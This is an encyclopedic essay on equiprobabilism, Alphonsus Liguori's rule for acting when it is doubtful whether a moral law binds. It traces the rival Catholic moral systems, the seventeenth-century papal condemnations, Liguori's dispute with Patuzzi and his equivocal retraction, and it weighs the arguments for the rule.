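# Equiprobabilism: Alphonsus Liguori's rule for acting under moral doubt

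## What problem was equiprobabilism meant to solve, and what were the rival rules?

Equiprobabilism is a rule in Catholic moral theology for people who cannot tell whether a moral or church law binds them. They may act as if free of the law when the opinion that it does not bind them has about as much support as the opinion that it does. If the opinion for the law clearly has more support, they must obey. The Italian theologian Alphonsus Liguori (1696–1787) adopted the rule around 1762 and became its best-known defender. By then Catholic theologians had been arguing for more than a century over how a person in moral doubt should act, and had proposed several other rules.

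The quarrel grew out of a practical difficulty in the confessional. Suppose that in 1650 a penitent asks whether he may eat eggs and cheese in Lent. People where he lives avoid them by custom, and he wants to know whether the custom has the force of law. The confessor studies the question, finds respected authors on both sides, and cannot settle it, but the penitent must decide what to do by Wednesday, when Lent starts.

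Theologians used *law* for any moral, divine or church rule that would forbid or require the act, and *liberty* for the state of not being bound by it. The *safe opinion* is that the law binds. A penitent who follows it and eats no eggs cannot break the law, whichever opinion is right. The *less safe opinion* is that the law does not bind, so he may eat them. "Safe" refers only to the risk of breaking the law, so a safe opinion can still be false.

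### Acting in doubt

Everyone agreed that the penitent could leave the eggs alone. Eating them was the problem, because everyone also agreed that a person may not act in practical doubt, meaning while still unsure whether the act is lawful. Connell explains in *Morality, Systems of*, a New Catholic Encyclopedia article, that someone who does what he thinks may be wrong shows that he is prepared to do wrong. Theologians read the same demand into Paul's remark that whatever is not from faith is sin, taking "faith" to mean certainty that one is doing right.

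Study, however, had left the penitent with only an opinion. Moral theologians addressed this by separating the speculative question of whether the custom binds from the practical question of whether this man, having looked into the matter and found no answer, may eat the eggs. A *reflex principle* is a general rule that lets a person still in doubt about a law be certain that acting is permitted. The most familiar is "a doubtful law does not bind". Another is the legal maxim of *possession*, that in case of doubt, whoever already holds something keeps it.

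The penitent first tries to find the truth, with effort proportionate to the importance of the matter. If he is still in doubt, he applies the principle, which he takes to be certain, that a doubtful law does not bind, and concludes that he may eat. He remains unsure whether the custom binds, but he is now sure that he does no wrong by eating. If the custom does bind, he commits a *material sin*, an act that breaks the moral law whether or not the agent is to blame, but not a *formal sin*, the kind for which God holds a person responsible.

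The Paris theologian Jean Gerson (1363–1429) had earlier given more cautious advice. He coined the term "moral certainty" for the degree of assurance that suffices for a clear conscience (Hubert 2023, *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality*). Gerson told anxious Christians to override slight doubts, but to hold off acting when both sides seemed equally probable, until reason, advice or prayer gave them more to go on. The later rules were for people who had done all that and were still undecided.

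A reflex principle can remove blame for an act but cannot change the act's effects, which limits its use. Connell imagines a pharmacist with twenty bottles of a medicine, one of which contains poison. The pharmacist may not sell any of them, however likely it is that a given bottle is harmless, because a maxim about doubtful laws would not protect a customer from the poison. Similarly, a priest may not ordinarily baptise with a liquid that is only probably water, because the baptism might be invalid. The rival rules applied to cases where the only evil to fear was a material sin.

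In those cases, according to Catholic Answers' *Probabilism* (2019), an online text of the old Catholic Encyclopedia's article, the whole dispute was about how good the opinion for liberty must be before anyone may move from speculative doubt to practical certainty.

### What "probable" meant

A good opinion was a "probable" one, which then meant that it had enough support to justify a reasonable person in accepting it as true, while admitting that it might be false. Schuessler (2026), in *Probabilitas*, traces this older sense of the word to Aristotle's notion of a reputable opinion, one held by all or most people, or by the wisest of them. Scholastic writers applied this notion to people competent in the subject.

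In the second half of the sixteenth century, theologians began to put more weight on arguments. Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican professor at Salamanca, defined a probable opinion as one that wise men uphold and the best arguments confirm, and this definition became standard. It led to a distinction between *intrinsic* probability, which comes from the strength and number of the reasons for an opinion, and *extrinsic* probability, which comes from the assent of competent judges. A parish confessor who could not weigh the reasons could still look up who had held the opinion.

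Catholic Answers reports that probabilists, the party that grew up around Medina's teaching, usually considered an opinion well enough supported if five or six theologians of notable prudence and learning had each reached it independently. Their support no longer counted if church authority had decided against the opinion or if they could not answer an argument against it. Writers who merely collected other people's opinions did not count. A single theologian of exceptional standing could be enough, and Liguori later had that standing.

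A decree of 18 March 1666, printed in Catholic Fidelity's *sources of catholic dogma 1100-1200*, condemned the proposition that the Lenten custom of abstaining from eggs and cheese was not evidently binding. After that, the penitent could no longer rely on older authors, even six of them.

Theologians ranked opinions as more, less or equally probable, without assigning them numbers between 0 and 1. Schuessler finds such a ranking in Antonio de Córdoba's work in 1569, about eighty years before mathematicians began to put probability on a numerical scale. In scholastic usage, a claim and its denial could both be probable, since competent people could have respectable grounds on each side. On the modern scale, their probabilities add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls.

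Calling an opinion probable therefore meant that it met a threshold of respectability, while calling it *more* probable ranked it above a rival. An opinion could be less probable than its rival and still be respectable, much as a physician today may think a colleague's diagnosis is the less likely one without thinking it unreasonable. Schuessler compares this to what philosophers now call reasonable disagreement.

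### The five rules

The strictest rule was *tutiorism*, from the Latin for "safer", which held that in doubt one must follow the safe opinion. In its strict form, rigorism, one may not follow even the most probable opinion for liberty without direct certainty. Connell distinguishes this from a milder form that accepts an opinion for liberty if it is most probable, meaning far stronger than its rival. Catholic Answers treats the two as one system, which causes some confusion in the literature.

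Probabiliorism allows one to follow the less safe opinion only if it is the more probable. If the two opinions are equally probable, one must follow the law. In *Probabiliorism*, Connell requires the opinion for liberty to be *certainly* more probable, which he equates with much more probable.

Under *equiprobabilism*, a person who doubts whether a law exists may follow the opinion for liberty if it is as probable, or nearly as probable, as the opinion for the law. If the doubt is whether a known law has ceased to bind, the person must follow the law when the two opinions are equally or almost equally probable. The person may not follow an opinion for liberty that is clearly less probable in either case.

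*Probabilism* dispenses with the comparison. One may follow a solidly probable opinion for liberty even if the safe opinion is certainly more probable, and it makes no difference whether the doubt concerns a law's existence or its end. *Laxism* dispenses with "solidly" too, so that a slight probability is enough. (A much later proposal, compensationism, also takes into account how important the law is.)

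The table shows the verdicts when it is doubtful whether a law exists. The figures represent the probability of the less safe opinion. They are a modern illustration that no party to the dispute used.

| Rule | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutiorism, strict form (rigorism) | must obey | must obey | must obey | must obey | must obey |
| Tutiorism, milder form | may act | must obey | must obey | must obey | must obey |
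| Probabiliorism | may act | may act, if the margin is certain | must obey | must obey | must obey |
| Equiprobabilism | may act | may act | may act | must obey | must obey |
| Probabilism | may act | may act | may act | may act, if the opinion is solidly probable | must obey |
| Laxism | may act | may act | may act | may act | may act |

Each rule in the table permits everything that the rule above it permits, and something more. The rules differ in more than the probability they require, however, as the entry for probabilism at 0.3 shows. Whether an opinion is solidly probable depends on its arguments and its authors, so the figure alone does not settle it. At 0.3, probabilism accepts a view held by six good theologians but not a private hunch.

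Catholic Answers describes further restrictions that probabilists placed on their rule. A person who regards the safe opinion as morally certain may not rely on someone else's contrary opinion. Nor may anyone use opposed probabilities on the same occasion if doing so would certainly violate one obligation or another. For example, a priest late on a Friday night may not both eat meat, on the grounds that Friday has probably ended, and put off the day's last prayers, on the grounds that it probably has not.

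### From Medina to the middle position

Medina's rule departed from the older norm, which, as Schuessler describes it, let people follow either the more probable opinion or the safer one, and required the safer one only where there was a risk of especially serious harm. Some medieval writers sound much stricter. William of Auxerre wrote that anyone who doubts whether an act is a mortal sin and does it anyway sins mortally. Connell doubts that confessors applied such statements literally and suspects that ordinary practice was closer to probabiliorism.

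In a 1577 commentary on Thomas Aquinas, Medina proposed that anyone may lawfully act on a probable opinion, even when its rival is the more probable of the two. The formula spread quickly through all the religious orders. The Jesuit Anthony Terill, himself a probabilist, later wrote that Catholic theologians of every school had accepted it until 1638. Terill exaggerated slightly, since Catholic Answers names a few dissenters, but Schuessler also finds that almost all Iberian scholastics were probabilists by the middle of the seventeenth century and that serious opposition grew only from the 1640s.

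Some authors used the new freedom to defend very lenient conclusions. The encyclopedia article *Laxism* names Juan Sánchez, Tommaso Tamburini and Juan Caramuel among the theologians who favoured the laxist principle or solutions that followed from it. The reaction began in Belgium and France, where the Jansenists, followers of the bishop and theologian Cornelius Jansen, took up tutiorism. In 1653 Pope Innocent X condemned five propositions drawn from Jansen's book *Augustinus*; two years later the theologians of Louvain condemned probabilism. One of them, the Irishman John Sinnich, taught that even a most probable opinion in favour of liberty was no excuse. Catholics outside the Jansenist movement also took strict views. Quantin (2015), in *Catholic Moral Theology, 1550–1800*, describes a rigorism that had links with Jansenism but was distinct from it, and that gradually spread to the whole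 Church.

The most damaging attack was a literary work, Pascal's *Provincial Letters* of 1656–57. In it, a monk explains that a single "very grave doctor" may make an opinion probable, because a man devoted to study would not hold it without good reason. The narrator remarks that one doctor may then "turn consciences round about and upside down as he pleases". This is a caricature compared with the test of five or six independent theologians, but it resembled a real claim. In 1665 Alexander VII, who had condemned the *Letters* eight years before, also condemned the claim that an opinion in a modern author's book should count as probable so long as Rome had not rejected it. Catholic Fidelity also prints that proposition.

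The religious orders took sides. Medina and the leading Dominicans after him had been probabilists, but in 1656 a general chapter of the order, with Alexander VII's encouragement, urged all members to adopt probabiliorism, and most Dominican theologians did so from then on. The Jesuits remained the main defenders of probabilism. Tirso González, a Jesuit at Salamanca, wrote a book defending probabiliorism, but in 1673 the head of the Jesuits refused to let him publish it. Innocent XI intervened with a decree in June 1680. The text in Catholic Fidelity's *source of catholic dogma 1200-1300* directed that Jesuits be free to write for the more probable opinion and against its rival, but did not require them to give up probabilism. González became head of the order in 1687 but could not publish his book until 1694.

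Rome ruled out the two extremes, laxism and strict tutiorism, which are the bottom and top rows of the table. In March 1679 Innocent XI condemned 65 propositions, among them the laxist principle that whoever relies on a probability, "however slight", always acts prudently. The list also included the view that a judge may decide a case on the less probable opinion. On 7 December 1690 Alexander VIII condemned the strict tutiorist proposition that one may not follow even the most probable of probable opinions. Milder tutiorism escaped formal condemnation and kept a few defenders into the eighteenth century. The popes did not choose between probabiliorism and probabilism, which Quantin interprets as a deliberate effort to preserve theological pluralism.

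That left room for a position between the two, and older writers had already supplied part of the argument for it. Francisco Suárez, a Jesuit whom historians treat as a typical probabilist, had written that greater probability is a kind of moral certainty, provided the excess is certain. One can argue from this that when the safe opinion is clearly more probable, no real doubt remains, so the maxim about doubtful laws does not apply. When the two opinions are close in probability, the doubt is real and the maxim applies. In the early eighteenth century three theologians, Amort, Rassler and Mayr, defended a rule of this kind. Some writers class them as moderate probabilists, but Catholic Answers counts them as equiprobabilists in all but name, decades before Liguori took the same position.

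## What exactly does Liguori's rule say, and how did he arrive at it?

Alphonsus Liguori was born near Naples in 1696, the eldest son of a naval officer, and according to the encyclopedia article *Alphonsus Liguori, St* he had a doctorate in civil and canon law at sixteen. After about ten years at the Naples bar he lost a case in which bribery had played a part, and he left the courts to study theology, as Weiss (2015) recounts in *Vom Jansenismus zum Liguorismus in der Beichtpastoral (1700-1850)*. He founded the Redemptorists, a congregation of priests who preached missions among ordinary people, and in 1762 he became bishop of Sant'Agata dei Goti. His main work, the *Moral Theology*, was a manual for confessors that he kept revising into his eighties. He liked to remind people that he had been an advocate. Weiss thinks he saw himself primarily as the penitent's advocate, and professed a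 moral system mainly because the times required one.

### From the strict view to the benign one

Liguori's teacher, Giulio Torno, gave him two manuals, one by Louis Abelly, a probabilist, and the other by François Genet, a severe French probabiliorist. Liguori chose Genet, who recommended keeping to the law when two opinions were equally probable. Genet also encouraged confessors to refuse or postpone absolution, because he thought a real conversion takes time. Liguori wrote in 1764 that he had long been a fierce defender of probabiliorism, although he also claimed never to have sent a penitent away without absolution.

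Hearing confessions on the missions changed his mind. There, he wrote, he came to understand why most upright and wise men used the *sentenza benigna*, the "benign" view, his name for the more lenient teaching. *Theologia moralis juxta doctrinam S. Alphonsi Mariae de Ligorio*, Aertnys's Redemptorist manual of 1886, quotes at length from the foreword to the *Moral Theology*, where Liguori explained what was wrong with severity. Some authors, he complained, sew cushions for sinners to rest their heads on, while others confuse advice with commandments and load consciences with new duties. Because of the severe authors, he said, some people come to believe that an innocent act is a mortal sin, do it anyway, and so sin mortally. Other people find the demands so heavy that they think salvation impossible and stop caring about it.

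On this view, a confessor who wrongly forbids something can cause sins. According to Weiss, who draws on the historian Jean Delumeau, the second harm was that strictness in the confessional led many French Catholics to give up confession and the sacraments altogether. Liguori left probabiliorism because he thought some of its decisions had this effect.

He found the change hard. He suffered from religious scruples, and Weiss says it took all the authority of his spiritual directors, Bishop Tommaso Falcoia and the Redemptorist Paolo Cafaro, to keep him on his new course. In 1748, to train young Redemptorists as confessors, he published the first edition of the *Moral Theology* as notes on a manual by the Jesuit probabilist Hermann Busenbaum. A year later he defended probabilism in a Latin dissertation, arguing, in the words of its title, for the moderate use of a probable opinion "in competition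 with a more probable one". He defended it again in 1755.

### The quarrel with Patuzzi

In 1758 the Dominican Giovanni Vincenzo Patuzzi argued in a two-volume treatise that probabilism was false, absurd and dangerous to anyone who practised it. Miele (2011) describes Patuzzi as a follower of the tutiorism of another Dominican, Daniele Concina, and calls the controversy that followed the riskiest of Liguori's life. The controversy occupied Liguori for much of the 1760s.

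Liguori answered Patuzzi in 1762 with a short dissertation in Italian on the moderate use of the probable opinion, in which he adopted equiprobabilism. He no longer defended following an opinion that was clearly less probable than its rival, the part of probabilism that its critics found hardest to accept. He still defended the freedom to act when the two sides were about equal, though Patuzzi's party rejected that too. Patuzzi replied in 1764 under the pen name Adelfo Dositeo. Liguori published an *Apologia* the same year and another treatise on the subject in 1765.

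The exchange became personal. Patuzzi advised Liguori to consider whether he might be guilty before God for holding to his lenient view. In a letter of 16 January 1764, Liguori suggested that Patuzzi might have more to answer for, because he had persuaded his penitents that they had committed formal sins when in God's eyes they had not. In April 1765 Liguori asked Eusebius Amort, the German theologian who had defended a similar rule decades earlier, to write against Patuzzi so that he would not have to oppose him alone. Historians know of no reply. Antonio Tannoia, Liguori's first biographer, wrote that Patuzzi lost the dispute but remained unconvinced.

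Liguori was sceptical about how theologians came to take sides in such disputes. In a 1757 dissertation, which Aertnys also quotes, he remarked that he had never read of a Franciscan adopting Dominican doctrines, or of a Dominican adopting Franciscan ones. Yet any of these men would have defended the other side if he had joined the other order.

He restated his rule in the sixth edition of the *Moral Theology*. Harty's *Probabilism* (1911), the Catholic Encyclopedia article that Catholic Answers reproduces online, dates that edition to 1767. (Weiss counts the editions differently and puts a seventh in 1763.)

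### The three propositions

In its developed form the rule has three parts:

1. If the doubt is whether a law exists, one may follow the less safe opinion when it is as probable as the safe one, or nearly so.
2. If the doubt is whether an existing law has ceased to bind, one must keep the law when the two opinions are equally or almost equally probable.
3. In either kind of doubt, one must follow the safe opinion when it is certainly more probable.

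Liguori's dissertation of 1762, as Harty summarises it, allows a person to act on the less safe opinion when it is equally probable, but forbids this when the safe opinion is "notably and certainly more probable". Neither proposition mentions whether a law has ceased. Mausbach's account of Liguori's rule in *Catholic Moral Teaching* doesn't mention this either. It says that the maxim that a doubtful law does not bind applies when the arguments are of roughly equal weight, and that otherwise the law binds if it is more probable. For the three-part version, Harty refers to the *Institutiones Morales* of Marc, a nineteenth-century Redemptorist. Both Harty and Connell, in *Equiprobabilism*, nevertheless treat the distinction between whether a law exists and whether it has ceased as part of the system Liguori defended. The three-part arrangement is best credited to the later manuals, even if Liguori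 accepted everything in it.

The words "notably and certainly" set two conditions. The safe opinion must be much stronger, and the person must be sure that it is. If someone thinks the case for the law is only slightly stronger, or suspects that it is much stronger but cannot tell, the two opinions still count as nearly equal, and the person may act if the doubt is about whether the law exists. Nobody said exactly where near-equality ends.

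Connell gives examples of the two kinds of doubt. A person doubts a law's existence when he wonders whether there is such a law or whether it extends to the present case. He doubts whether a law that certainly existed still binds him when he wonders whether he has already fulfilled it or has a dispensation from it. The penitent who asked about eggs in Lent had the first kind of doubt. A man who vowed to fast for a day and cannot remember whether he did has the second kind, and he must fast unless he has notably better reason to think that he already did.

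Both verdicts follow from the maxim of possession. Liberty is in possession until a law is established, so a person may act freely when the arguments for and against the law are equally strong. Once a law is established, it is in possession, and a person must observe it until there is a stronger case that it has lapsed.

### One clock on two nights

Suppose that church law forbids meat on Fridays, and a traveller is offered ham when his unreliable clock shows a few minutes to midnight on Thursday. The clock may be slow, and he has no better reason to think that it is still Thursday than that Friday has begun. His doubt about this fact leads to a doubt about law, namely whether the prohibition applies to him yet. He was free to eat meat all day, so liberty is in possession, and he may eat the ham.

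On Friday night he is offered ham again, and the clock is no more reliable. He is exactly as unsure whether Friday has ended as he was the night before about whether it had begun. But he has been under the prohibition all day, so the law is now in possession and he must not eat the ham.

A probabilist would let him eat on both nights, as long as the opinion that he is free to eat is solidly probable, because probabilists hold that liberty is always in possession.

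| What the evidence suggests | Equiprobabilist on Thursday night | Equiprobabilist on Friday night | Probabilist on either night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly more probable that he is free to eat | may eat | may eat | may eat |
| About equally probable either way | may eat | must abstain | may eat |
| Clearly more probable that the law binds him now | must abstain | must abstain | may eat, if the opinion for liberty is solidly probable |

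The distinction between existence and cessation matters only in the middle row, where neither opinion is clearly more probable. When one opinion is clearly more probable, the equiprobabilist follows it on both nights.

The two kinds of doubt are sometimes hard to tell apart. On Friday night the traveller might say he doubts whether the law of abstinence extends to the present minute, which sounds like one of Connell's doubts about existence. An equiprobabilist can answer that the rule depends on the situation before the doubt arose, and the law was certainly in force on Friday evening. This answer works well for clocks, vows and dispensations, where nobody doubts what the situation was at some earlier moment. It is less helpful with an old custom whose origin is as obscure as its present force.

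### Where the rule does not apply

Both equiprobabilists and probabilists applied their rules only to whether an act is lawful. Except in cases of necessity, they did not rely on a merely probable opinion to decide whether a sacrament is valid, as in the earlier example of baptism.

The same restriction applies to any end that a person is obliged to secure. He must use means that are certain to achieve it when such means are available. The theologians' main example was eternal salvation.

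A third restriction protects the established rights of other people. Suppose a man once owed his neighbour 100 ducats, and the evidence is about equally good that he did and did not repay them. If he could apply probabilism here, he might keep all the money because his belief that he had paid was solidly probable. According to Harty, the prevailing view was that justice requires equality between the parties, so he must pay at least a share in proportion to the doubt (*pro rata dubii*), in this case 50 ducats. This is unusual in a literature that otherwise avoided numbers. Under the other rules an act is either permitted or required, but a debt can be divided, so the amount due can vary with the strength of the doubt.

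### Did Liguori change his view or only his wording?

Probabilists have sometimes argued that Liguori changed his mind only once, when he gave up probabiliorism. On their account, the formula of 1762 was a new way of explaining which opinions are solidly probable, and it excluded any opinion that is clearly outweighed. They hold that he remained a probabilist and had found a better way to keep out laxism.

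The titles and propositions of his own works count against this. In 1749 he set out to defend following a probable opinion even when the opposing opinion is more probable. In 1762 he ruled this out whenever the opposing opinion is notably and certainly more probable. If an opinion for liberty has good arguments and six respected authors behind it, but clearly weaker support than its rival, the earlier dissertation appears to permit a person to follow it and the later one appears not to. Towards the end of his life, Liguori also often said that he was not a probabilist.

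Liguori confused matters by calling himself a probabiliorist. Chiovaro (1997), in *S. Alfonso Maria de Liguori*, quotes a letter of March 1767 in which Liguori justifies the label by saying that he forbids following the less probable opinion for liberty when the opinion for the law is certainly more probable. He adds that anyone who demands the safer course between two equal opinions is a tutiorist. But in ordinary usage that demand was part of probabiliorism. Liguori had redefined the term so that his own rule came under a respectable label.

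Liguori had reason to want a respectable name. The government of Naples had suppressed the Jesuits, and officials there and in Sicily suspected the Redemptorists of carrying on Jesuit moral teaching. In October 1775 the minister Bernardo Tanucci ordered an investigation, and the crown's prosecutor, Fernando de León, made Liguori's theology a central part of the case against the Redemptorists. The following January the case went to the body that had ordered the suppression of the Jesuits.

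A printed leaflet, pasted into a copy of the *Moral Theology* that belonged to the priest Tommaso Tortora, appears to date from this crisis. In it Liguori "absolutely" rejects probabilism, calls himself a probabiliorist and says he had revoked his adherence to the benign view many years before. He adds that if he were saying this for private ends and against his conscience, he would think himself damned. Someone wrote "1778" on the leaflet, but Chiovaro argues from the letters that it was in use by early 1776. Tanucci was unimpressed when he heard of the retraction and concluded that others had made Liguori do it.

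The leaflet even states that one may not follow an equally probable opinion, which looks like a denial of equiprobabilism. But Liguori could write this without giving up his rule. In a letter of August 1772, he explains that a person may act when the opinions are equal because the law has not been properly made known. The probability of the opinion for liberty does not by itself justify acting. A reader who did not know this distinction would have taken the leaflet for a much larger concession than it was. Chiovaro finds the leaflet equivocal and compares it to an advocate's effort to save what he could, in this case Liguori's religious order and the substance of his moral teaching. Tanucci fell from power in October 1776, and the talk of a retraction soon stopped. Liguori's 1779 edition of the *Moral Theology* softens some positions but contains no declaration of probabiliorism.

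Political pressure therefore explains the label better than the rule. Liguori published his two propositions in 1762, years before officials in Sicily and Naples took up his theology, and he did not withdraw them when the danger passed.

The new rule may have made little difference. Pietro Paolo Blasucci, who led the Redemptorists in Sicily, wrote privately in April 1769 that Liguori's "equiprobable" amounted to a defence of the "pure probable". Blasucci was hardly a neutral judge, since less than two weeks earlier he had assured a government adviser that he and his fellow missionaries would blush to profess the Jesuit system. But Weiss, who had no such worries, also concludes that Liguori's equiprobabilism hardly differed from Jesuit probabilism, and that he distanced himself from the Jesuits more for reasons of church politics than of substance.

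The manuals support this judgement for doubts about whether a law exists. Harty compares the works of moderate probabilists with those of equiprobabilists and finds little practical difference between them. He does not claim this about doubts over whether a law has ceased, where the two schools openly disagree, as they do about the traveller on Friday night. Liguori most likely did change his principle in 1762, but without changing many of the answers he gave to confessors.

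Jesuits and Redemptorists quarrelled over their moral systems throughout the nineteenth century. In 1873, *Vindiciae Alphonsianae* defended Liguori's teaching against the criticisms of the Jesuit Antonio Ballerini. When Germany expelled the Redemptorists in the 1870s as an order related to the Jesuits, they campaigned to return partly by arguing that the two orders taught different moral systems.

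## Do the arguments for equiprobabilism succeed?

By the early twentieth century, each argument had a standard reply. Harty collected them in his Catholic Encyclopedia article on probabilism. Davis (1943), in *Moral and Pastoral Theology*, a Jesuit probabilist's manual, examined Liguori's three propositions and tried to refute two of them. He accepted the other, that a person may act when the opinions for and against a law's existence are about equal, because probabilists allow that and more. Equiprobabilists had to defend it against the stricter schools.

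### Freedom when the opinions are equal

The equiprobabilists' simplest argument was the maxim that a doubtful law does not bind. They said a law is strictly doubtful when the reasons for and against it are equal or nearly equal, so the penitent who asks about Lent may eat his eggs. But a probabiliorist could deny that the maxim covers this case, so equiprobabilists still had to explain why doubt removes an obligation.

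Liguori reasoned that a law does not oblige anyone until the legislator has properly made it known, or *promulgated* it. For example, a decree that a ruler signs but never publishes binds no one. Aquinas had written that a precept binds a person only through his knowledge of it, and Davis holds that reasonable doubt about a law's existence amounts to a lack of promulgation.

Probabilists used the same argument for their wider rule. They said that if a solidly probable opinion denies that there is a law, the legislator has not made his mind clear, and the law does not bind even if the opposite opinion is more probable. Harty reports two equiprobabilist answers. One is that a solidly probable opinion shows only that the law has *probably* not been promulgated, and whether such a law binds is the point in dispute. The other starts from the agreed view that someone who acts on a mistaken opinion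 for liberty commits a material sin. Nobody can break a law that was never promulgated, even materially, so the law must have been promulgated in such a case.

Both answers also damage Liguori's case. When the opinions are equally probable, the law is as likely to have been promulgated as not, so the equiprobabilists' own reasoning leaves open whether it binds. And if the Lenten custom does bind, the penitent who eats eggs commits a material sin even if the authors were evenly divided. An equiprobabilist who uses these answers against a probabilist therefore cannot use the argument from promulgation against a probabiliorist.

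He can repair the argument by redefining promulgation, so that a law is promulgated to a person once the case for it is strong enough that prudence requires him to accept it. Prudence requires this when the law is clearly more probable, but not when the opinions are equal, so in the equal case the law is certainly not promulgated to him. The equiprobabilist Wouters argued in this way about *invincible ignorance*, which a person cannot overcome and which excuses him. On his view, nobody is invincibly ignorant of a law if ordinary prudence obliges him to assent to it as the more probable opinion.

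With this change, the equiprobabilist must either drop the answer about material sin or distinguish promulgation to the community from promulgation to the individual. His position also depends on the claim that prudence can oblige someone to accept the more probable opinion. Davis denies this, holding that a more probable opinion obliges us only to admit that it is more probable.

The remaining argument is that the penitent is in possession of his liberty. Strict theologians had rejected this long before Liguori took it up. Henricus de Sancto Ignatio, in *Ethica Amoris* (1709), devoted a chapter to the rule that, when the probabilities are equal, a person may not do a morally doubtful act on the pretext that he possesses his liberty. The maxim about possession comes from property disputes, in which a court can usually see who is occupying the land, but the penitent is trying to find out whether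 he has any liberty to eat eggs.

Probabilists and equiprobabilists would answer that the human will is free by nature until a law limits it, so the burden of proof falls on the law. Not all Catholic theologians accept this premise. Cloutier and Koerpel (2021), in *Beyond the Law-Conscience Binary in Catholic Moral Thought*, trace the opposition between law and freedom largely to William of Ockham, the fourteenth-century philosopher who held that freedom comes before any natural inclination. They argue that for Aquinas, the natural inclinations to goodness and truth are the source of freedom. Someone who agrees with Aquinas has little reason to presume that people are free until a moral law is shown to bind them.

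### When an old law may have lapsed

Equiprobabilists defend their rule for laws that may have lapsed by saying that the law is in possession. Probabilists reply that liberty is always in possession, because only a person who was already free can be put under an obligation. Davis adds that if it is doubtful whether a law has been revoked, it is just as doubtful whether it still exists, so the law can no longer be called certain.

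The point about prior freedom proves little. A borrower was free before he borrowed, but that does not mean the lender must keep proving that the debt is unpaid. Davis is right, however, that "the law is certain" can only mean that the law was once certain.

Equiprobabilists also argued that if a law probably still binds, a person cannot be morally certain that he does right in ignoring it. But this argument would also rule out actions that equiprobabilists allow. When the traveller's clock leaves him unsure on Thursday night whether Friday has begun, the law of abstinence probably binds him too, yet equiprobabilists let him eat the ham.

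Davis thinks the rule about lapsed laws would torment anxious people, who would have to perform a duty "a second, a third and a fourth time" after probably fulfilling it already. For most people this is an exaggeration. A man who cannot remember whether he kept his vow to fast will fast on Tuesday and remember on Wednesday that he did. But a scrupulous man, as Liguori himself was, may doubt the second fast as much as the first and could go on repeating it indefinitely.

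A harder question is what possession adds once a person has taken all the evidence into account. Suppose a diocese has an old fasting rule, and bishops have repealed one in ten rules of this kind. A parishioner finds a letter that mentions the repeal of this one. Such a letter is nine times as likely to turn up if the bishop has repealed the rule as if he has not. Out of 100 similar rules, 10 are repealed and 90 are in force. The letter multiplies the weight of the 10 by nine, which gives 90 against 90, so the rule is as likely to have been repealed as to be in force.

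The parishioner has already taken into account that the rule was in force, which is why fairly strong evidence of repeal brought him only to an even chance that it had been repealed. If he now treats the rule's earlier force as further evidence that it still binds, he counts the same fact twice.

An equiprobabilist might say that "equally probable" refers only to the arguments for and against repeal, such as the letter, and leaves out the rule's earlier force. Possession is then counted only once. But the law may then be clearly more probable when everything is included, and the duty to follow a clearly more probable law would already cover it, so a separate rule for laws that may have lapsed would be unnecessary.

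The better defence treats possession as a way to settle ties, not as evidence, much as a court relies on the presumption of innocence when the evidence is inconclusive. This avoids double counting, but a rule for ties needs its own justification. Vows have a fairly good one, because a man who could escape a vow whenever he was unsure that he had kept it would have a motive to be careless about remembering. It is difficult to find a similar justification in the case of the traveller's clock, since on both nights he runs the same risk of a material sin and would give up the same ham by abstaining.

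Connell calls possession the fundamental principle of the system. The same point applies when liberty is in possession, because the penitent's freedom last week is no extra evidence that he is free in Lent. The presumption in favour of liberty has to rest on the value of freedom, or on the harm done by imposing laws that do not exist.

### When the law is clearly more probable

Equiprobabilists and probabilists disagreed most sharply over whether a person must follow a law that is certainly more probable. Wouters argued that a person must seriously try to harmonize his actions with objective morality, and that someone who acts on the less probable opinion is not trying. Probabilists answered that this reasoning leads to rigorism. If the aim is harmony with morality, the most effective way to achieve it is to follow the safe opinion every time, since a person who never eats eggs in Lent cannot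 break a law against eating them. Because Rome had condemned rigorism in 1690, they concluded that the argument had to be faulty.

This is an effective reply to Wouters, but an equiprobabilist can state the aim differently. A person may want to avoid every possible breach of the law, or he may want to act on a true view of what the law requires. If he wants the second, treating an innocent act as forbidden is also a mistake. Liguori gave up probabiliorism because he thought confessors did harm by such mistakes. The second aim does not lead to rigorism, because someone who holds it will follow the law when it is clearly more probable and liberty when that is clearly more probable.

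The search for truth does not fully justify equiprobabilism. A person who only wanted to be right as often as possible would obey a law that seemed even slightly more probable than not. Liguori leaves him free until the difference is notable and certain, and the justification for that margin has to come from the presumption in favour of liberty.

Davis objects that degrees of probability are not degrees of truth. An act either conforms to the moral order or does not, and opinions that once seemed more probable have often proved false. That is so, but opinions that seem more probable should prove false less often than their rivals, since otherwise there would be no point in ranking opinions.

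Equiprobabilists and probabilists also disagreed about whether stronger reasons destroy the force of weaker ones. Equiprobabilists held that they do, so that an opinion clearly outweighed by its rival is no longer truly probable. Probabilists replied that this need not happen if the arguments have different sources. In the case of the eggs, one party might rely on the wording of an old decree and the other on how people in the region have always behaved. A better reading of the decree strengthens the case for the law but doesn't weaken the evidence about behaviour. Probabilists added that even when both sides argue from the same text, the weaker opinion keeps some probability as long as the stronger one falls short of certainty. But that would be true of a very weak opinion too, and probabilists require the opinion for liberty to be *solidly* probable.

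Schuessler gives a good reason for respecting an outweighed opinion. Members of a group that has to decide something together may compromise by acting on a view that some of them think less likely to be true, provided that it is reasonable. This is sensible advice for people who have to live with one another's judgements, but it applies less clearly to a man who has examined both sides himself and finds the case for the law clearly better. Davis says that such a man may still act on the weaker opinion, since it "may be quite true". The equiprobabilist seems to have the stronger argument, at least where the man is relying on his own judgement.

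Probabilists also appealed to the Church's rules for interpreting its own laws. Under these rules, burdens are read narrowly and favours broadly, obscure matters are given the least demanding reading, and an unclear law counts against the legislator, who could have spoken more plainly. Probabilists argued that God is no more exacting a legislator than his Church. Equiprobabilists answered that these rules apply only to laws that are really doubtful, and that many of them were written for courts and must be applied to conscience with care.

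Both sides claimed support from Innocent XI's 1680 decree about Tirso González. Rome published the authentic text only in 1902. Under the decree, González was to defend the more probable opinion "freely and fearlessly" and attack the view that one may follow a less probable opinion against a more probable one "known and estimated as such". The head of the Jesuits was to inform all the order's universities that anyone could write in support of the same position.

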